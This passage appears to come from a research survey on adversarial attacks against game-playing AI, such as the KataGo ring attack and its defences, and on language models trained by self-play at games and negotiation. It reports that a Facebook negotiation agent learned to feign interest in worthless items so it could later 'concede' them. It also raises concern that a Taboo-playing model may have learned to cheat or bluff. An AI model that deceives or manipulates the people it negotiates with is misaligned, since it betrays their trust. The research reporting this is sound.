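| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

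The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. This cycle runs from near the bottom of the skill range to the top, whereas under the spinning-top hypothesis, cycles occur mainly among players of similar, middling skill.

People could reproduce the wins without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

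KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

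### Three defences, and new adversaries for each

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up with three defences, and trained fresh adversaries against each.

The simplest defence was to continue KataGo's own training on hand-written positions, which had run for 1.4 years by May 2024. The researchers also tried a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players.

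| Defence | New adversary's method | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
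| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because the transformer trained only briefly and the adversary's total includes all its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made that capture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network's input includes the moves this rule forbids.

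The defences did make attacks harder. The elongated ring attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each version of KataGo in the arms race quickly learned to beat the previous round's adversary in over 95% of games. However, the final version lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo at equal search, so becoming more robust may have made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play.

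The arms race also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they attacked, but the ninth adversary then beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore suggest that ways to generate varied attacks with less compute might eventually lead to a robust program.

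### Solly and OpenAI Five

Solly, the Liar's Poker agent in *Beyond Reasoning*, became harder to exploit as self-play continued. It plays a reduced version of the game in which each player holds three private digits from 1 to 3. Players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. Once everyone else has challenged the final bid, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each of them one unit if it was not.

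For the three-player game, the researchers trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. The exploiters' average reward fell from about 1.0 per round to about 0.25 as Solly's training progressed. An exploiter that won every round with a correct bid would average 2 per round. Solly was about equally hard to exploit from all three seats.

The exploiters were small networks with three layers of 64 units, each trained for a million steps. Their falling rewards could therefore reflect their own limits as well as Solly's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that quadrupling the layer size did not raise the score, so size was probably not the obstacle. But a different learning algorithm, longer training or a gradual curriculum like the one used in Go might have found more weaknesses. The game is also small, with about 10^17 states in the three-player version,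 compared with roughly 10^172 in Go.

Even these exploiters won 56% of 1,000 hands in the two-player game, where an equilibrium player would have broken even. Former Wall Street traders with decades of experience at Liar's Poker won 52% of 100 two-player hands against Solly. In the three-player game, Solly won 54% of 100 hands. Both 100-hand samples are too small to separate skill from luck.

OpenAI Five was tested by human opponents looking for weaknesses, not by an agent trained to exploit it, and its first public matches exposed some. In August 2018 it beat a team of very strong players in two games, then lost a third in which the audience had deliberately chosen bad characters for it (OpenAI, 2018). It lost twice more to professionals that month, and The Wire observed that its characters seemed reluctant to split up.

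Shortly before the final version opened to the public in April 2019, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a low-effort strategy that the program handled badly. One team arguably did, and accounted for ten of the program's 42 losses. According to ONE Esports, the team won those ten games in a row using "split-pushing", which means attacking in several places at once instead of fighting as a group. Berner and colleagues describe the final program as relying heavily on large group battles, which may be why split-pushing worked.

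The other 28 winning teams shared 32 victories, so the trick did not spread widely in the four days. GamesBeat reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours against the program, much less practice than a trained adversary gets. Even extensive human use can miss a weakness, since enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years before an automated attack revealed the ring.

### Why does self-play leave such weaknesses?

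These agents may fail in odd positions because self-play never visits them. A strong Go player has no reason to build a huge ring, so the copy it plays against never learns to punish one. The success of KataGo's hand-written positions against the original adversary supports this explanation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds further support. It starts self-play from positions drawn from existing data, which led to low exploitability with a fixed amount of computation in games where ordinary exploration rarely reaches the important situations. This method could also bias the equilibrium that agents learned when information was hidden, and the paper offers a partial remedy.

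KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many old ones, so lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation. The new rings differed in size or in the shape of the stones inside, which barely matters to a human defender. This suggests that the network had learned a faulty shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and that further training corrected it only for familiar shapes.

KataGo's developer suggested that convolution caused the weakness, because a network that works outwards from small neighbourhoods might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. The transformer also lost, so the weakness does not require convolution, though the choice of network may still affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed in transformer layers. In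 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. However, the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, which would have been a harder test.

Both of the networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned Go from a million games between strong human players, without the self-play that Tseng and colleagues had named as a likely remaining cause. The convolutional network was still very vulnerable. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too. The most plausible account combines the two explanations: the network learns a shortcut that nearly always works, and its training games, whatever their source, contain too few exceptions to correct it. Self-play adds a difficulty, because an opponent with the same blind spot cannot exploit it.

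Another explanation is that training stopped far from equilibrium. A player that loses on average over alternating seats in a two-player zero-sum game cannot be at equilibrium, so the practical question is whether more of the same training would help. It helped Solly, at least at first, but for OpenAI Five, starting again worked better. After the matches, OpenAI trained a new copy from scratch in the final version of its training environment. Within two months, and with about a fifth of the original's computing power, the new copy was winning over 98% of games against the version that had beaten the champions. Berner and colleagues report that the original, which they had repeatedly modified during training, had plateaued at a lower level of skill. The new copy's wins showed that the original was far from equilibrium, even though the new copy had not trained specifically to exploit it.

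More training did not remove KataGo's weakness. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its training compute nearly doubled between the network that Wang and colleagues first attacked and the May 2024 network, which still lost most of its games to the ring attack. Gleave and colleagues suggest that such a weakness can persist because self-play can settle at a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from small changes to its policy but a very different policy would win easily. They suggest that an adversary trained from random parameters can find that policy because it starts away from the equilibrium.

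A more varied population of opponents might help self-play escape such traps, but the direct evidence is mixed. In another of Ding's comparisons, exploiters beat league-trained agents 94% of the time from either side. They beat agents trained by plain independent learning 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other. Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can improve robustness, though the league results show hardly any gain. Ding also concludes that none of the methods came close to equilibrium.

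### Does it matter if opponents cannot practise?

Tseng and colleagues measure how hard an agent is to exploit by its training-compute robustness, the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games. For a 50% share, this can never exceed the agent's own training compute, since a second copy of the agent would win half the games. A figure close to that limit would suggest that such weaknesses matter only if an opponent can probe the agent at length. The December 2023 KataGo and the one from the arms race were far below the limit. When these agents searched 512 visits per move, adversaries trained with 5 or 6% of the agents' training compute won more than 80% of games, although more search made the attacks much less effective.

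The reply is strongest when opponents meet the agent only a few times, cannot obtain a copy of it, and cannot share what they learn. AlphaStar's anonymous games on the public ladder met these conditions. An agent that guards a single, private transaction might have similar protection.

Attackers have a much better chance when they can practise on a similar program. Without further training, the adversary that had learned only against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the human expert who understood the adversary's strategy also beat Leela Zero. One attacker can therefore do the search that takes a lot of computing on an open program, then share a method that others can use with very little effort. A language model that negotiated for thousands of customers would give its opponents a similar opportunity.

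A dedicated opponent can exploit some weaknesses without long probing of the particular player. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of flawed opponents and let it use the hands already played. It learned to exploit weak play, even by kinds of opponent it had not trained against, without doing worse against equilibrium players. These were ordinary errors, probably much easier to detect than KataGo's blind spot, but the agent had learned in advance and needed only the earlier hands to adjust.

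An agent could also keep learning while attackers probe it, so that they have no fixed target. Tseng and colleagues proposed this defence but did not test it. It conflicts with normal practice in safety-critical work, where, as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers usually validate a system and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

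## What happens when language models play games against themselves?

Like AlphaStar but unlike AlphaZero, a language model has learned from human data before it starts playing against itself. It has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it can usually state the rules of noughts and crosses, give some poker advice and describe how people haggle, although it may apply this knowledge badly.

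The actions are also different. A chess move is one of a few dozen options, while a language model's move is a whole written response, usually some reasoning followed by a short command such as "bet". The model writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a complete response y, given the state of the game s, is therefore a product over its tokens:

π(y | s) = π(y₁ | s) × π(y₂ | s, y₁) × π(y₃ | s, y₁, y₂) × …

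The game program reads only the command, but training changes the probability of every token, including those in the reasoning, which is how practice at a card game can affect a model's mathematics. Generating games also takes a lot of time and compute, because a single move can be thousands of tokens long.

A single model usually plays both sides, and the prompt specifies its role. This saves memory, and the opponent improves along with the learner. However, each game then pushes the model's weights (its adjustable parameters) in two directions, because one role's win is the other's loss.

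### An early experiment with Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a conversation game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly before the attacker says it. The defender can end the game by announcing a guess, which wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If neither player wins within the turn limit, the game is a tie. A program can find the winner by searching the text for the word, so the game needs no judge.

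The method, SPAG, had two stages. The researchers used two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, which could not reliably follow the rules, so they first trained both to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. In the second stage, self-play, each model played a frozen copy of itself, with a different secret word in each game, and learned from the winner's responses. The researchers discarded the loser's responses because training on them was unstable and damaged the models' general use of language. They repeated the self-play stage three times.

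LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight standard tests, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after the third round of self-play. Part of this gain may have come from ordinary instruction-following examples that the researchers mixed into the self-play training. When they trained the imitation model on those examples without self-play, it scored 51.2, about 1.4 points below the self-play model.

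The models also won more often against GPT-4 after each round, although the win rates exclude games in which a model broke the rules. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the models had learned to cheat or bluff. That is a reasonable concern, since the attacker's whole task is to lead someone into saying something they did not mean to say.

### SPIRAL: one model in both seats

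In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) dropped the imitation stage and updated the model continually as it played noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, two players each receive one card from a three-card deck and can bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wheat and wood, which they value differently.

The winner of a game receives +1 and the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw. A trade in Simple Negotiation can benefit both players, but this scoring makes the game zero-sum.

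SPIRAL learns by a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. After a game, it changes the weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y | s, role, game), summed over the responses that the player wrote.

The second factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make response y more likely. The advantage, A, determines how far to move, and a negative value makes the response less likely. The simplest choice is to set A equal to the final reward R, so that training makes every response in a won game more likely and every response in a lost game less likely.

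This causes trouble when one seat is better than the other, as in noughts and crosses, where moving first helps. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each game and role, called the baseline b, and sets A = R − b. Suppose the player moving second wins 40% of games and loses 60%, for an average of −0.2:

| Seat | Baseline b | Advantage of a win | Advantage of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
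| Moving second | −0.2 | 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2 | −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8 |
| Moving first | +0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |

With a separate baseline for each seat, a win from the worse seat counts for more than a win from the better one, and the advantages in each seat average zero. For the player moving second, who wins 40% of games, the average is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Without the baseline it would be −0.2, so training would tend to discourage whatever the model wrote in that seat. This effect cancels out over enough games, but it adds a lot of noise in a small batch. A single baseline for both seats would not help, because the two players' rewards in a zero-sum game add up to zero, so the baseline would be zero.

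Without the separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to bare commands such as "bet", and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues report various points for this collapse, all between 100 and 200 training steps. With the baselines, responses remained about 1,300 to 1,500 characters long. The reward depends only on the commands, so it gives the model no direct incentive to reason.

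### How much did reasoning improve?

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a text predictor from Alibaba with four billion parameters that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each and took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. The researchers then tested the model on six sets of math problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a test of knowledge across many subjects.

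| Training given to Qwen3-4B-Base | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games | 39.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 games | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 47.9% |

For imitation, the researchers used wins by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, playing against itself. Self-play did better than imitation even when the researchers doubled the number of games to imitate. The main result varied by only about half a point when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Direct training on mathematics did slightly better than self-play, but it needed a collection of problems with known answers.

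Almost all of the gain came from Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Liu and colleagues argue that games teach general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and it identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions late in training. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove that the model learned them from the games.

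A less ambitious explanation is that training taught a raw text predictor to write an orderly solution and finish with an answer. Three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points from self-play, while three models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained only 1.4 to 2 points. If poker taught new reasoning skills, the second group would probably have gained more, although these models may also have had less room to improve on some tests.

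### A closer look at the games

Liu and colleagues also measured how often their models beat Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model that took no part in the main training. The comparison included three new games. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid. In Pig Dice, they can keep rolling to add points but lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about which of several statements is true.

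| Game | Base model | Ordinary instruct model | Multi-game self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

Self-play tripled the base model's average win rate, but the result was only 1.9 points higher than that of an ordinary instruct model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no SPIRAL training. The self-play model did better than the instruct model in five games but much worse in Simple Negotiation, even though it had trained on that game. A specialist trained only on Simple Negotiation also did worse than the instruct model, with a win rate of 39.1%. One possible reason is that a model that bargains only with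 itself learns which offers its own copy accepts, and Gemini responds differently.

Before training, the base model won less often than a player making random moves in both noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. Its games against itself averaged 1.7 moves before training and 9.6 at the end. A game of noughts and crosses takes at least five moves to win, so many of the early games probably ended because of an invalid move. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning to make valid moves.

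In some games, win rates against Gemini are also a poor measure of skill. Each of the three single-game specialists won at least 97% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but when the specialists played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

A separate set of results in *SPIRAL* shows much higher win rates for the model against Gemini at the end of training: 83.3% in noughts and crosses, 62.5% in Kuhn poker and 56.3% in Simple Negotiation. The poker and negotiation figures in that set are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each test used very few games.

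There is better evidence that the skills extend to larger versions of the same games. In Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three, the self-play model won 50.1% of its games and the imitation model won 28.6%. With eight kinds of goods to trade instead of five, the self-play model won 31.0% and the imitation model won 8.7%.

### MARSHAL: cooperation and credit for each turn

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced Simple Negotiation with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints so that they can play the cards in the right order. Both players earn a point for each card played correctly.

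SPIRAL gives every response in a game the same credit, while MARSHAL credits each turn with only the rewards from that turn onwards. If a player's four turns earn 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, MARSHAL gives them totals of 2, 2, 1 and 1. It then subtracts the average for the player's role, much as SPIRAL does. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on their games with SPIRAL's way of assigning credit. In a larger version of Hanabi that it had not trained on, this model scored 5.5 instead of 36.8, on a scale where 0 is the worst result observed and 100 is the best possible.

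Using separate baselines for each role mattered less when both roles earned similar rewards, as in Hanabi. This supports the explanation that the baselines work by correcting for differences in reward between roles.

Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the three small games also improved its play in larger ones. Its score rose from 7.3 to 53.9 in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with more situations than Kuhn poker, and from 10.5 to 21.6 in Connect Four. The poker opponents played equilibrium or near-equilibrium policies, and the Connect Four opponents used tree search.

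Yuan and colleagues then tested four-billion-parameter models in systems where several copies work together on mathematics and science questions. MARSHAL's training raised the average score by 3.5 points when the copies debated and by 3.0 points when they cooperated. The largest single gain was 10 points on a mathematics competition, or three more correct answers out of 30. When the models worked alone, MARSHAL's main model averaged 62.8%, slightly below the 63.8% for SPIRAL's model on the same tests.

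### Is a copy a better teacher than a fixed opponent?

Liu and colleagues also trained the base model on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 34.0% to 33.4% when the opponent was Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and to 29.6% when it was Mistral-Small-3. Self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4%.

The researchers attribute this to the learner finding a trick that beats the fixed opponent and then no longer improving. As evidence, they report that its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0 to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 51 to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. The self-play figure is weak evidence, because two nearly identical models will split their games about evenly whether they are improving, stagnating or cycling through the same strategies.

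The opponent's strength may explain part of the difference. After 16 steps, the learner was still winning none of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. If every game ends in a loss, the baseline approaches −1, the advantage approaches −1 − (−1) = 0, and the model learns almost nothing. Self-play largely avoids this problem because one of the two copies wins every game that is not a draw.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar advantage for self-play in unfamiliar games. A model that learned noughts and crosses from a fixed tree-search program played that game better than the self-play model. But in Connect Four, it scored 20.4 when moving first, while the self-play model scored 30.7.

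Their poker result was more extreme. A model that trained against an equilibrium policy for Kuhn poker scored 0 in every other game. The researchers call this overfitting, but an equilibrium policy is also a poor opponent to learn from. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has the same average payoff against an opponent that picks each move at random with equal probability, so a learner cannot discover which mixture of moves to play. In Kuhn poker, some blunders do lower the average payoff, but a learner has the same difficulty with choices such as how often to bluff.

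The opponent may matter less for general reasoning than SPIRAL's experiment suggests. *GIFT* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play noughts and crosses against one of two fixed opponents. The model's success rate was 75% after training against Qwen3-14B and 46% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The choice of opponent had relatively little effect on general tests, and the model that did better at the game did slightly worse in mathematics. Because both opponents were fixed, this result doesn't rule out a special benefit from self-play.

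### New reasoning, or more reliable use of old reasoning?

A model can score higher on a test because it solves new kinds of problem, or because it more often finds solutions it could already find some of the time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They studied Absolute Zero, a form of self-play in which one model writes programming problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers.

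Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, pass@1 is 5% but pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Training that raises the success rate to 50% would greatly improve pass@1 but barely change pass@100. If training instead let the model solve a problem it could never solve before, pass@100 would rise too.

Self-play improved results when the models had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the original models did as well or slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives no probability. This limit may be less strict than it sounds, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, and repeated training can make a very rare success common. The experiments covered only two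 models, with three and seven billion parameters, and did not include games between opponents.

The study also found that the models' output became less varied during training. If the same happens in competitive games, self-play could make a model's choices more predictable, which is a serious weakness in poker or matching pennies.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate AlphaZero-like programs to play four board games against themselves, rather than relying on the language model as its own opponent. Each program searched 50 lines of play before a move. The researchers turned the search records into written explanations that compared the chosen move with an alternative and described a likely reply. They replayed the moves to check that the explanations were correct.

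In the most successful version, the language model wrote its own answer to a position. A frozen copy that was also given the expert's explanation then assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moved the model's own probabilities towards the copy's. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in 15 unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%.

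Most of this gain did not require self-play. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues applied the same training method to moves and brief explanations from a simple rule-based program. This raised the mathematics average to 33.9%, accounting for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained. The search records had a clearer effect on game play, where the control won 35% of games. Neither source of explanations noticeably improved mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B, or for Qwen3-8B when it reasoned before answering.

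These scores also depend on test conditions. The same paper reports an average of 24.1% for Qwen3-4B-Base before training, while the figures in *SPIRAL* for the same model and the same six tests average 32.4%. The gap of about 8 points is close to the gain that SPIRAL reports on these tests, so comparing a trained model from one paper with an untrained model from the other would be misleading.

### Are the trained models hard to exploit?

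Improving at mathematics and winning more games against Gemini do not show that a model is hard to exploit. KataGo had far more impressive results than any of these models, yet it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. The experiments with SPAG, SPIRAL, MARSHAL and Self-Play Search Distillation did not include a best-response test.

MARSHAL's equilibrium opponents do not look for weaknesses, so they are not a substitute for opponents that do. A poker player who never bluffs may lose nothing to an equilibrium opponent, even though a more observant opponent could stop calling that player's bets.

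An exact test is feasible for the smallest games. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player must decide, and Leduc hold'em has 936, so *NashPG* (2025), a study of methods for finding equilibria, calculates exploitability exactly in both. A researcher could ask a language model for 1,000 responses in each of Kuhn poker's 12 situations, estimate how often it bets, calls or folds, and compute the best response to those frequencies. The total of 12,000 responses would be far fewer than SPIRAL generates in one training run. MARSHAL's version of Kuhn poker would suit this test, but SPIRAL's also shows the model earlier rounds, which adds situations.

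Larger games require a trained exploiter, which takes a lot of compute with language models. *Beyond Reasoning* measured each exploiter's progress over 1,000 rounds of play after every 5,000 steps. SPIRAL's model writes about 2,000 tokens per move by the end of training, so even at one move per round, each measurement would take two million tokens, not counting the exploiter's practice games.

Piche and colleagues ran such a test on language models, in games where both players can gain from cooperation. Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play made their models greedy, so the researchers used Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages an agent to help the other player when its own recent results are good and to stop helping when they are bad. They then froze the resulting agent and trained a new model against it.

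The new model did not learn to exploit the frozen agent, and the two ended up cooperating, but GPT-OSS-120B gave up more and more of the coins in the same kind of test. This is direct evidence that self-play can make a language model more resistant to a learning opponent, although a different training method might still find a weakness. The agent succeeded by making cooperation the more profitable choice for its opponent, which is different from achieving low exploitability in a zero-sum game.

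## Can language models learn to negotiate by self-play?

As noted earlier, the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to bargaining.

In a small bargaining game, two players must divide ten coins, and each secretly writes down how many it wants. If the demands add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to ten is a Nash equilibrium. For example, a demand of 7 is the best response to a demand of 3, and 3 is the best response to 7.

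Suppose one self-play run settles on 7 coins for seat A and 3 for seat B, while another settles on 4 and 6. If the first run's seat-A player meets the second run's seat-B player, they demand 13 coins between them and get nothing, although both are playing equilibrium policies. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy would secure the value of the game against any opponent, but here it works only if the opponent's policy is compatible with it. Play between copies of one model never exposes this problem, because the copies have learned the same convention.

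Economists have long tried to work out which division rational bargainers would choose. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues review the main answers in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). John Nash's solution predicts an equal division when both sides have the same fallback. Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which players take turns making offers and the coins lose value with each delay, also leads to a single outcome. If the coins lose a tenth of their value each round, the player who offers first gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. However, each player must know how quickly the coins lose value for the other. When such information is private, there can be many equilibria.

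Language models differ in their bargaining conventions. Bergemann and colleagues had models trade goods, giving the buyer and seller each a private price limit. The seller got 51.5% of the available gain when DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, and 67.7% when OpenAI's o3 played both roles with the same goods.

### Keeping an agent close to human conventions

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person knew only their own values for the items, which totalled ten points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, then improved it with reinforcement learning as it negotiated against another copy of itself.

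When the researchers updated both copies, the language drifted away from human English. They therefore froze the partner as a model trained only to imitate people, and made one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The strongest version of the agent also planned ahead. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the one with the best average result.

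| Agent | Score against the imitator | Agreements | Score against people | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training and planning raised the agent's score against the imitator by almost three points, but did not raise it against people. The agent had learned to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent had also learned to feign interest in worthless items so it could later "concede" them.

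An agent trained by self-play also did better among copies of itself than among strangers in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to succeed. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned a version without messages purely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in the two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, an agent based on human data lost badly against six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents based on human data. Self-play had led DORA to an equilibrium very different from the way people play.

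*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that if players could also send messages, self-play from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Its remedy is to plan with a penalty for departing from human play. In its basic form, the rule is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, as predicted by a model trained on human games, u(a) is the action's expected value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose that people choose a worthless action 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time:

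| Action | Human likelihood | Value | Weight if λ = 1 | Probability | Weight if λ = 0.2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 77% | 0.9 | 6% |
| Better | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27 | 23% | 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8 | 94% |

The larger λ is, the more the agent imitates people rather than pursuing value. Even at λ = 0.2, if people chose the better action only once in a million times, the agent would choose it about once in 7,000. Conventions that no person would recognise therefore remain rare unless they are very valuable.

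Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, were rated first and third in a 200-game tournament with human players, some of them experts. Meta's Cicero (2022) extended the approach to games with conversation by combining a similar planner with a language model trained on messages from human games. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Like AlphaStar, these agents depended on a large record of human play.

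### Haggling models and their copies

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models better at haggling without changing their weights. Two models haggled over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, another copy of one player's model acted as a critic and gave that player three suggestions. The player then started a new game with the suggestions and its earlier conversations in its prompt, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5, had no memory of earlier games.

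One round of advice from a critic raised GPT-3.5's average selling price from $16.26 to $17.03. Three random suggestions from a researcher-written list raised it to $16.83, so the critic's reading of the conversation added little. Improving as a buyer was harder. GPT-4 cut its average price by $3.00, but the two weaker models managed at most $0.50. Over five rounds, sellers got higher prices but closed fewer deals. Because the opponent never learned, this was closer to coaching one player than to self-play.

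Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained the model on both sides of the negotiation. They returned to the books, hats and balls but varied the objective. If a player's items are worth X to that player and the partner's items are worth Y to the partner, the player's reward is

R = X + wY.

The game is cooperative when w is 1, mixed as in the original when w is 0, and zero-sum when w is −1. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that scored above average. They repeated this up to ten times, then paid crowdworkers by the point to play against the models trained on the cooperative and mixed games.

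| Objective | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (w = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed (w = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The improvement carried over to games with people, but it came mostly from learning to reach a valid agreement. Before training, only 6.8% of self-play games ended in one. In the mixed game, training raised this rate to 96.4% in self-play and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people. Among the mixed games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not rise during training. Only 49% of all mixed games with people ended in a division where neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

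Training on a few human games also produced much of this benefit. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the mixed game after training on 300 of the human games that Lewis and colleagues had collected. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7.
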